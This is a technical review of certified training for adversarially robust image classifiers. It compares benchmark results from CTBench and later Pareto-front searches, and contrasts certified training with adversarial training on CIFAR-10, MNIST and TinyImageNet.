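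At 2/255, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are all more than six points above IBP and CROWN-IBP, and a little over two points above TAPS. MTL-IBP leads STAPS by only 0.04 points and SABR by 0.38.

The averages also suggest that some of the main results are high partly by chance. If the fixed seed were no better than the others, about half of the 30 certified accuracies should exceed their three-seed means, but 23 do. This would be expected if the team chose settings by their scores with that seed.

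Mao and colleagues write that in most cases their improvement over the published figure is larger than three standard deviations. For certified accuracy, their tables support this in 15 of 30 cases. Twelve of those 15 belong to IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR, and none is at CIFAR-10 8/255. The comparison may understate CTBench's improvement, though, because according to the paper, published figures are the best of three seeds, which is higher than their average would be. This can't be true of every published figure, since De Palma and colleagues repeated their runs on only one benchmark.

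### Clean accuracy as a bonus

CTBench keeps certified accuracy as the main metric. Mao and colleagues include adversarial accuracy for reference and describe improvements in clean accuracy as "a bonus". They want researchers to measure certified accuracy with the same verifier and time limit for every method, and to tune older baselines as carefully as new ones.

The choice of objective lowers clean accuracy at CIFAR-10 2/255. Compared with its published result, MTL-IBP gains 1.17 points of certified accuracy but loses 1.29 points of clean accuracy, so their sum falls slightly, from 143.35 to 143.23. The trade-off looks worse on the three-seed means, with 0.76 points gained and 1.20 lost.

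De Palma and colleagues had used an α of 0.004 at this radius, but CTBench tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. A larger α lowers clean accuracy, although the clean loss that CTBench mixes in, with a weight of 0.1, should raise it. CTBench selected 0.01, the smallest value it tried, so a smaller one might have done better still.

Kaulen and colleagues object that tuning for certified accuracy alone favours one end of the trade-off, and that it markedly reduced clean accuracy on some benchmarks. They found an MTL-IBP configuration with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy, both higher than in CTBench's result, so at least part of the lost clean accuracy was avoidable.

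Mao and colleagues say they aim to maximise certified accuracy for consistency with earlier work. They acknowledge the trade-off with clean accuracy and plot it for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As in the original papers' curves, certified accuracy peaks and then falls as the IBP regularisation weakens, while clean accuracy keeps rising.

These curves justify the objective better than precedent does. Regularising more strongly than at the peak of certified accuracy lowers both certified and clean accuracy, so nobody should want to do it. The peak is therefore one end of the useful range, and finding it doesn't require deciding how to weigh clean accuracy against certified accuracy. But a user may prefer a point in that range with higher clean accuracy, and comparing methods at their peaks doesn't show which is best there. In practice, Mao and colleagues also consider clean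 accuracy. At 8/255, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 0.03 points below the published figure, they point out that its clean accuracy was 0.93 points higher.

### Methods fail on many of the same images

Two methods with the same certified accuracy could succeed on quite different images. To find out whether they do, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks were certified on each test image and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the failure rates range from about 36% to 44%, and multiplying all six gives an expected count of about 35 images in 10,000 on which every network fails.

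| Setting | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The observed overlap is far larger than it would be if failures were independent. This is also true across network sizes. On MNIST at 0.3, the five-layer IBP network failed on 771 images and the seven-layer one on 620. Both failed on 526 of the same images, compared with the 48 expected under independence. Verifiers agree even more closely. MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at CIFAR-10 2/255, so the choice between them could hardly change a ranking. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training on easier images first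 might help.

The independence hypothesis is easy to reject, however, because some images are hard for any classifier. Part of the overlap must therefore come from ordinary misclassifications, and the counts don't separate these from images that the networks classify correctly but the verifier cannot certify.

The images on which methods differ are more informative for comparing them. The methods differ on only 368 MNIST images at 0.3, so the whole ranking in that setting depends on less than 4% of the test set. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they differ on 3,339 images. Together, the networks certify 7,650 images in that setting, while MTL-IBP, the best single network, certifies 6,441. Other methods therefore certify 1,209 images that MTL-IBP does not, which the totals for each network do not show. A user could not simply combine these proofs, because that would require knowing in advance which network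 to trust on each image.

### Corrupted images

Ordinary image corruptions, such as blur or a change in brightness, can alter many pixels by more than ε, which a certificate does not cover. Mao and colleagues tested the networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to the MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set for CIFAR-10. None of the networks were trained on these corruptions. The score is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by clean accuracy.

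On MNIST-C, certified training often helped a great deal or did serious harm, depending on the corruption. It did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their edges but worse on the stripe corruption. Both did badly when the brightness changed. Across the two datasets, both kinds of training helped against local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation but did worse than standard training when brightness or contrast changed. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that the training protects a small neighbourhood around each image, and a global change moves the image well outside it.

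The methods' ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with their ranking on MNIST-C, and the paper describes the CIFAR-10-C results as consistent with this. A user who expects bad lighting or a dirty lens therefore can't choose a method by its certified accuracy. But the evidence that certified robustness and resistance to corruption are unrelated is weak. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 the six methods' mean certified accuracies span only 0.3 percentage points. Their order is therefore partly chance and could not predict much even if the two properties were related.

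On CIFAR-10-C, the score also does not reflect large differences in clean accuracy, which is 91.27% for standard training and 54.28% for MTL-IBP at 8/255. If the standard network kept 70% of its clean accuracy on some corruption and the MTL-IBP network kept 90%, the MTL-IBP network would have the better score but would classify only about 49% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 64% for the standard network.

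## Pareto fronts: comparing methods across the whole trade-off

CTBench compares methods near their highest certified accuracy. In 2023, Nurlanov and colleagues called for evaluating the whole trade-off, and in 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared methods over a range of trade-offs. They searched for the best configurations of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP and compared the resulting curves, but left out TAPS and STAPS.

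### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search found a SABR configuration with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, which dominates MTL-IBP's originally published result of 80.11% and 63.24%. It doesn't dominate an MTL-IBP configuration from the same search with 79.87% and 64.54%, because that one has higher certified accuracy. The choice between those two depends on whether 2.09 points of clean accuracy matter more than 0.43 points of certified accuracy.

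A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that none of its other results dominate. Along the front, one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. Nobody can try every configuration, so a published front is an approximation that a longer search might improve.

Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. With two accuracies it is an area, containing every pair of accuracies that the front matches or beats, down to a chosen reference point. Kaulen and colleagues print three results from the IBP front on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With clean accuracy first, they are (75.26, 54.29), (71.40, 55.54) and (69.18, 55.99). If the reference point is (0, 0), each result covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that the three rectangles cover together. The first rectangle is the widest. The other two each add a thin strip on top:

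75.26 × 54.29 + 71.40 × (55.54 − 54.29) + 69.18 × (55.99 − 55.54) ≈ 4,206.

Dividing by 100 × 100 gives about 0.421. This figure is not in the paper, which lists 0.399 for the IBP front in this setting, measured from the same reference point. Adding results to a front can never shrink its area, so the paper's table must use lower accuracies, most likely from the fast verifier that guided the search, and the two figures are not comparable.

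The choice of reference point also affects how much each result contributes to the area. The first of the three results alone covers 97% of the area measured from (0, 0), but 92% of the area measured from (60, 40), where the other two contribute more.

### How the search works

The search varies 12 to 14 settings at once, depending on the method. All methods share ten of these, including the learning rate, the strength of the L1 penalty, and the ratio of the training radius to the test radius. The others are specific to each method, such as κ for IBP, the size of the small box for SABR, or α for MTL-IBP. The search is now part of *CTRAIN*, RWTH Aachen University's open-source library for certified training.

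Kaulen and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier configurations to choose the next one. Each run begins with ten random configurations. The program trains a network with each, measures its clean and certified accuracy, and fits a Gaussian process to each measure. These models predict the accuracy of an untried configuration and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then picks the configuration with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, trains a network with it, and refits the models with the new result included. The expected gain can be large because the models predict good results, or because their predictions are uncertain and the results might be very good.

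Each run ends after 100 configurations. For each method and setting, the team merged the fronts from three runs with different random seeds, so that the result would not depend on a single run that got stuck. The total of 300 trials is close to the roughly 250 that CTBench needed to find one configuration.

Some configurations are of no practical interest, such as those that turn SABR or MTL-IBP into adversarial training. The team therefore set minimum accuracies:

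| Setting | Minimum clean accuracy | Minimum certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40% | 25% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 20% | 15% |

Running branch and bound on every trained network would take too long, so the search computes certified accuracy with three incomplete verifiers. It runs them from fastest to slowest (interval bounds, CROWN-IBP bounds, then CROWN), each only on the images that the faster ones leave undecided.

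When the search ends, the team applies complete verification to the configurations on the front. If there are more than five, the program first groups those with nearly identical accuracies and picks one at random from each group. The verifier is α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program, run with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The team kept the verifier's default settings so that no training method would benefit from special tuning. The certified accuracies from this step determine the final front.

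The team trained in batches of 512 images to make full use of its hardware, whereas earlier work on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet usually used 128. This may have lowered the results, since the team's preliminary experiments had suggested that larger batches hurt certified training.

### Which methods form the combined front

The table shows the two ends of each method's front. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

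| Method and end of the front | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, highest clean | 75.26 / 54.29 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| IBP, highest certified | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP, highest clean | 79.49 / 54.13 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| CROWN-IBP, highest certified | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
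| SABR, highest clean | 83.10 / 60.03 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 42.27 / 23.13 |
| SABR, highest certified | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, highest clean | 81.54 / 62.82 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 39.80 / 30.45 |
| MTL-IBP, highest certified | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Kaulen and colleagues then pooled all four methods and kept only the results that no other method's result dominates. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP remain. SABR leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues call them complementary.

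The evidence for this is much stronger on TinyImageNet. There, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.81 points higher than SABR's, while its best clean accuracy is 2.47 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 0.12 points, or 12 images in 10,000. The paper acknowledges that this margin is small but concludes that MTL-IBP "consistently" gives the strongest guarantees at small radii.

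Even on TinyImageNet, the search may have missed part of the MTL-IBP front, which has only two points. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports four MTL-IBP training runs on the same dataset, with an average clean accuracy of 41.20%, higher than either point, and an average certified accuracy of 26.37%. SABR's front includes a configuration that beats both averages, with 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, so SABR still leads at high clean accuracy, but by less than the two-point front suggests. The search may have missed part of the MTL-IBP front because it did not allow α below 0.001, and both points are close to that limit.

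At CIFAR-10 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, are best at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP are best at high certified accuracy. Only the older two reach 60% clean accuracy, so they suit users who want that much and accept a certified accuracy of about 28%. Kaulen and colleagues describe the differences at this radius as modest and conclude that progress there has stalled.

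Plain IBP has the largest hypervolume at this radius, measured from the origin. Its two end points and one point between them cover an area of about 0.215. A front's area cannot exceed the product of its best clean and best certified accuracy, which is at most 0.214 for each of the other three methods. IBP ranks first in large part because of its high clean accuracy, however, and MTL-IBP still has the highest certified accuracy.

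SABR may also have been at a disadvantage at 8/255. The paper says that the search space includes all values from the literature, but the search limited SABR's small box to 0.5 of the full width, and Müller and colleagues had used 0.7 at this radius. SABR's configuration with the highest certified accuracy is at that limit, so a larger box might have done better. Its certified accuracy of 34.96% is also lower than in both earlier evaluations.

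The team also compared the methods on MNIST at radius 0.3, with a shorter timeout of 300 seconds. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined front, and IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the printed results, at 94.00%. The methods are so close that Kaulen and colleagues suspect a performance barrier and advise caution about claims of progress on this benchmark. The experiment also shows that the search can miss good configurations. For CROWN-IBP, the best certified accuracy it found was 93.25%, with 97.94% clean accuracy, while CTBench had reached 93.90% and 98.48%.

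### How the rankings moved

The next table gives certified accuracy (%) from the original papers, CTBench and the new fronts, in that order. The figure for each front is its highest certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 → 55.99 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 → 35.35 | 17.87 → 19.82 → 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 → 57.11 → 60.94 | 33.38 → 32.59 → 34.78 | 17.93 → 22.14 → 22.20 |
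| SABR | 62.84 → 63.61 → 64.49 | 35.13 → 35.34 → 34.96 | 20.46 → 20.96 → 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 → 64.41 → 64.61 | 35.44 → 35.41 → 35.74 | 26.09 → 27.73 → 30.67 |

MTL-IBP ranks first in every column of every evaluation, but its lead varies widely. On TinyImageNet, it led SABR by 5.63 points in the original papers, 6.77 points in CTBench and 1.81 points on the new fronts. In De Palma's repeated runs, the two methods were level, with average certified accuracies of 26.46% for SABR and 26.37% for MTL-IBP. Most of the lead in the first two evaluations therefore reflected how well researchers had tuned SABR. CTBench ranked SABR below CROWN-IBP on this dataset, but SABR's best result on the new fronts is 6.66 points higher than CROWN-IBP's.

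CROWN-IBP improved most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 53.97% to 57.11% and then 60.94%. Tuning is only one reason, since stronger verification alone had already raised the 53.97% to 58.19%. Kaulen and colleagues also changed the method by turning off loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of bounding each margin first, because training without it generally gave better results on CIFAR-10. They also restored two gradual shifts of weight that later work had dropped, one from the clean loss to the certified loss and the other from CROWN-IBP bounds to interval bounds. Their network's clean accuracy is 76.33%, almost nine points higher than in CTBench.

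IBP's highest certified accuracy at 2/255 is 55.99%, the same as in CTBench, but its front extends much further towards high clean accuracy. CTBench probably missed that part because it put too little weight on the clean loss. For the three IBP results used in the hypervolume example, the final weight on that loss is about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18, from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest. (This assumes that the paper lists the final κ as a fraction of the starting κ, which is how it describes the search.) CTBench used a weight of at most 0.3, so its search could not have found the first two.

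The paper also compares 24 earlier results with points on the new fronts. The new point dominates the earlier one in 19 cases. All five exceptions involve SABR or MTL-IBP, and four of them are on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gains are largest on TinyImageNet and smallest in certified accuracy at 8/255.

Better code is unlikely to explain these gains, because the team got similar or somewhat worse results when it retrained published configurations in CTRAIN. Under CROWN, for example, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 50.09% at 2/255 and 32.33% at 8/255, compared with published values of 51.35% and 34.64%.

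The team estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained. As expected, κ was important for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the box size for SABR, and α for MTL-IBP. But the training radius and the radius of the attack used in training often mattered too, and earlier studies had usually left such settings at standard values.

### Lucky configurations

The search trains each configuration only once, so a configuration with an unusually good run can enter the front, while a better one with a bad run can drop out. To measure this effect, Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds each and averaged the results. The averages no longer formed a front, because some configurations dominated others.

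They reply that training every configuration several times during the search would take too much compute. They also say they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw when training each method with three seeds.

That threshold is low. If two single runs each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.5 points almost half the time. The variation can also be larger: CTBench reports standard deviations of up to 0.68 points. Choosing the best of 300 trials also biases the result upward.

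This objection does not undermine the large gains. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is 7.9 points higher than in CTBench, and CROWN-IBP gains almost nine points in clean accuracy at 2/255. But MTL-IBP's lead of 0.12 points over SABR at 2/255 is too small to meet even the paper's own threshold.

### The cheap verifier as a guide

The search can only find the right configurations if the fast verifiers rank them in roughly the same order as complete verification does. For each front, Kaulen and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the two certified accuracies, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values range from 0.33 to 1.00 and average 0.76.

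| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet means little, because that front has only two configurations. The low values occur for SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii, where branch and bound adds most to certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% under fast verification and 63.24% under branch and bound. The search can therefore reject a network that would have scored highly under branch and bound, and nobody would notice, because only configurations on the front receive complete verification.

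The choice of verifier can reverse a ranking. In the paper's hypervolume table for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP leads SABR by 0.482 to 0.475. With the accuracies from complete verification, three reported SABR results alone cover a hypervolume of 0.535, while MTL-IBP's best clean and certified accuracies limit its whole front to at most 0.527.

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that correlations on the front give an incomplete picture. They argue that the fast verifiers must capture the most important differences, because the search found better configurations than any published before. This is good evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't show that the procedure finds the whole front. Also in the procedure's favour, the correlation is probably higher over all trials than on the fronts alone, since the full set would include many poor configurations that score low with both kinds of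 verifier.

The number of trials is another limit. Fifty trials per run usually approximated the Pareto front well, but CROWN-IBP's hypervolume at 2/255 still grew by 2.9% over the last 25 trials. Verification time mattered less, as the CIFAR-10 fronts changed little with a timeout of 100 seconds.

### Tuning on validation data

The main search chose configurations by their accuracy on the test set so that the results would be comparable with earlier work. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect on CIFAR-10, they set aside a random 20% of the training images, repeated the search with those images as the validation set, and scored the resulting networks on the test set.

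The fronts tuned on validation data were worse than the original ones everywhere at 2/255 for all four methods, and almost everywhere at 8/255. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. The same must apply to its own main fronts.

Part of the gap may instead come from having less training data. Setting aside 20% leaves 40,000 training images instead of 50,000, and networks trained on fewer images usually do worse. Retraining the chosen configurations on all 50,000 images would separate this effect from the bias of tuning on the test set.

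### A simpler search over one setting

Drawing a front takes much less compute if one starts from a good published configuration and varies only the setting that controls the trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues tested this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 20 values of α between 0.000001 and 1, kept the other settings from De Palma and colleagues, and compared the results with their own front using CROWN.

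The full search was competitive at both radii and sometimes better at 2/255. The authors stress that it needs no good starting configuration, whereas the simpler method relies on existing tuning. This matters most for a new method or dataset. For a well-studied method, 20 training runs came close to matching 300, at least at 8/255. The test also favours the full search, because its configurations were selected with fast verifiers, including CROWN, while De Palma and colleagues tuned theirs for branch and bound.

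### Whether later work uses the protocol

New methods from 2026 are still compared using single configurations. De Palma's February paper introduces CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one and also uses a certified loss. The paper reports one configuration per setting, but averages six training runs and gives confidence intervals. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reached 43.86% clean and 27.61% certified accuracy, compared with 41.31% and 26.45% for the same method without imitation. Since CC-Dist is better on both measures, single configurations are enough to show an improvement at that point in the trade-off.

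In June, Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT, a related method that trains a network to match the adversarially trained network's output probabilities instead of its features. They built it on CTBench, compared it mostly with CTBench's figures, and did not cite the new fronts, which may not have been public when they wrote. On TinyImageNet, they report 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy, which they describe as the highest certified accuracy among the methods they compared. A configuration on the SABR front is better on both measures, with 40.61% and 28.86%, and MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, AD-CERT's 53.69% and 35.84% beat the highest-certified result on three of the four fronts. The exception is SABR's, which has higher clean accuracy.

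Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist by running both with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. At CIFAR-10 2/255, AD-CERT had 79.21% clean and 65.20% certified accuracy, while CC-Dist had 81.04% and 59.80%. Neither dominates the other, yet they conclude that CC-Dist has the worse trade-off. CC-Dist's certified accuracy was almost five points lower in these runs than in its published result, which was 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified. They say that more tuning might narrow the gap and that the imitated network also differed. A Pareto front for each method, found by searching over its settings, would show whether CC-Dist can match AD-CERT's certified accuracy and how much clean accuracy it would lose by doing so.

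CTRAIN 1.0.0, from October 2026, runs such a search for a front with a single command, so researchers no longer have to write their own. It supports all six methods in CTBench as well as CC-Dist. The example in RWTH Aachen University's documentation uses 100 trials and the paper's minimum accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It then keeps the configuration with the highest certified accuracy, though a user can pick any other point on the front. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, also released 145 trained networks from their final fronts, so other teams can measure more of the networks' properties without repeating the search.

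## Adversarial accuracy: comparing certified with adversarial training

The benchmarks so far have mostly compared certified training methods with each other. The main alternative is adversarial training, which usually gives higher clean accuracy and often higher accuracy under attack, but few proofs of robustness. Adversarial accuracy can show what a user gives up to get these proofs, provided the attack is strong enough. Certified accuracy can't show this because it is close to zero for most adversarially trained networks.

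### Measuring accuracy under attack

A weak attack can leave adversarial accuracy far above true robust accuracy. One example is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at the original image. A network trained on such images can learn to resist only this single-step attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10. At radius 8/255, the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to almost zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was already zero by the third epoch, while accuracy under FGSM was still high, so testing with FGSM alone would have missed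 the failure.

The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a suite of attacks. An image counts toward adversarial accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Most of the attacks follow the gradient for many steps, using different loss functions. Square Attack instead searches at random without using the gradient, which helps when the gradient points the wrong way.

CTBench uses AutoAttack only for its two adversarially trained baselines, PGD training and EDAC. On the certified networks, it combines a PGD attack with the verifier MN-BaB's search for counterexamples during branch and bound. Mao and colleagues say the two procedures are about equally strong, with the combined one slightly stronger on certified networks. If so, the comparison is slightly unfair to certified training. The paper's tables don't give results for both procedures on the same network, so the size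 of the effect is unclear.

### The comparison in CTBench

The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 98.97 | 93.83 | 72.41 | 35.93 | 33.16 |
| EDAC | 98.95 | 95.02 | 72.42 | 42.48 | 33.16 |
| IBP | 98.27 | 94.30 | 56.10 | 35.48 | 19.84 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.23 | 94.29 | 57.28 | 32.77 | 22.31 |
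| SABR | 98.47 | 94.46 | 65.56 | 36.11 | 21.16 |
| TAPS | 98.58 | 94.66 | 62.62 | 35.69 | 21.71 |
| STAPS | 98.50 | 94.36 | 66.09 | 35.54 | 22.57 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.44 | 94.55 | 67.69 | 36.02 | 28.49 |

Adversarial training achieves clearly higher adversarial accuracy than certified training at the small radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP, the closest certified method, trails PGD training by just under five points on both datasets. At CIFAR-10 2/255, its clean accuracy is also almost ten points lower.

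On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, all six certified methods have higher adversarial accuracy than PGD training. The TAPS network's certified accuracy (93.95%) is higher than the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack (93.83%), so the TAPS network is more robust on this test set. EDAC still has the highest adversarial accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR's adversarial accuracy is 0.18 points higher than PGD training's, a difference of 18 images. SABR's certified accuracy varies by more than that between seeds, so the lead means little. EDAC is more than six points ahead of both.

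CTBench's PGD baseline, at 35.93%, also looks weak at this radius. For CC-Dist, De Palma trained the same seven-layer architecture with ten-step PGD, and it reached 41.62% under AutoAttack with 78.16% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used for AD-CERT reached 41.99%. A better-trained PGD baseline therefore removes the apparent tie with certified training. CTBench's lower result may reflect robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on test images declines as adversarial training continues.

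Even if the two methods really tied in adversarial accuracy, they would differ greatly in clean accuracy. At 8/255, CTBench's PGD-trained network classifies 78.71% of clean images correctly, and its SABR network only 52.71%. If a share p of a user's inputs is attacked as strongly as in the benchmark, expected accuracy is 78.71 − 42.78p for PGD training and 52.71 − 16.60p for SABR. PGD training is therefore more accurate unless more than 99% of inputs are attacked. A user who chooses SABR here needs a better reason than accuracy under attack, such as a requirement for proofs.

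### What "about zero" certified accuracy means

CTBench estimated the certified accuracy of both adversarial baselines, about zero, from only the first ten images in each setting. The verifier failed on all ten, which is good evidence that it cannot certify most images, but the estimate is rough. On TinyImageNet, the PGD-trained network withstood attack on only 33.16% of the images, so on average no verifier could have certified more than about three images in ten.

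De Palma checked similar networks much more thoroughly, running branch and bound on the first 500 test images with a limit of 600 seconds each. The adversarially trained networks had a certified accuracy of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, which supports CTBench's estimate, but on TinyImageNet it was 17.4%. If a network can be certified on 17.4% of images, ten images drawn at random will all fail certification about 15% of the time, so CTBench's test could have missed this.

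The 17.4% may be too high for the full test set, because the CC-Dist network was certified on 32.6% of the same 500 images, while CC-Dist averaged 27.61% on all test images. On ImageNet downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, the first 500 images gave 5.6% and the full set averaged 14.12%. That difference is too large for random sampling to explain, so the first images are probably not representative.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true robust accuracy of CTBench's PGD-trained network could be almost anything up to 72.41%, while MTL-IBP's is between 64.41% and 67.69%. The PGD-trained network is probably more robust, since AutoAttack is a strong test, but nobody has proved it.

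### The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is the share of undecided images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gap is 0.11 points (11 images) for IBP and 3.28 points (328 images) for MTL-IBP.

A network can have a smaller gap between adversarial and certified accuracy than another and still be less robust. IBP's gap is 0.11 points and MTL-IBP's is 3.28, but IBP is lower on all three accuracies: 67.49% to 78.82% clean, 56.10% to 67.69% under attack, and 55.99% to 64.41% certified. Even if every image that was neither certified nor successfully attacked counted as robust for IBP and not robust for MTL-IBP, MTL-IBP would be 8.31 points more robust. A network that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has no gap at all, but it scores only 10% on all three measures because the ten classes are equally common.

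The gap also depends heavily on the verifier. The next table shows the certified accuracy of the same six networks under each of three verification methods, and the gap that remains with the strongest method.

| Method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Under attack | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 0.17 |
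| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 1.35 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 |

The same MTL-IBP network ranks last, with a gap of 67 points, when verified with interval bounds, but first when verified with branch and bound.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy still indicates how precise an evaluation is. IBP's true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 points, so better verification can hardly raise its certified accuracy, but it could raise MTL-IBP's by as much as 3.28 points.

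### The 2023 comparison of convex relaxations

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) measures how much certified training reduces clean and adversarial accuracy. A convex relaxation replaces the exact behaviour of each ReLU with a larger, simpler region that a program can bound quickly. The paper compares adversarial training with four methods that use such relaxations, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The four methods are IBP, CROWN-IBP, Fast-IBP (the 2021 version of IBP that CTBench also uses) and COAP, which has the tightest bounds. The researchers attacked every network with a computationally intensive version of AutoAttack.

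The paper reports errors. Converted to adversarial accuracy in per cent, its ℓ∞ results include the following.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.2 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| COAP | 57.3 | 39.1 | 22.5 | 97.4 | 77.6 | 19.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.2 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 97.6 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
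| IBP | 47.4 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 97.4 | 90.9 | 85.3 |
| Fast-IBP | 52.4 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best relaxation, COAP, was 4.9 points behind adversarial training in accuracy under attack and about 17 points behind in clean accuracy. The differences were larger for ℓ2 perturbations, which are limited in overall length rather than in the change to each value. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 70.2% under attack, COAP 55.3% and Fast-IBP only 15.1%. Across both types of perturbation, the paper reports that the best relaxation was behind by up to 25 points in clean accuracy and 15 points in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by up to 35 and 20 points on TinyImageNet.

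In the ℓ∞ results, certified training sometimes beats adversarial training under attack. Fast-IBP does so at every MNIST radius. On CIFAR-10, the paper names Fast-IBP as the only certified method that wins, at 8/255, but in its table CROWN-IBP does slightly better still. At that radius, both methods have clean accuracy about 30 points lower than adversarial training.

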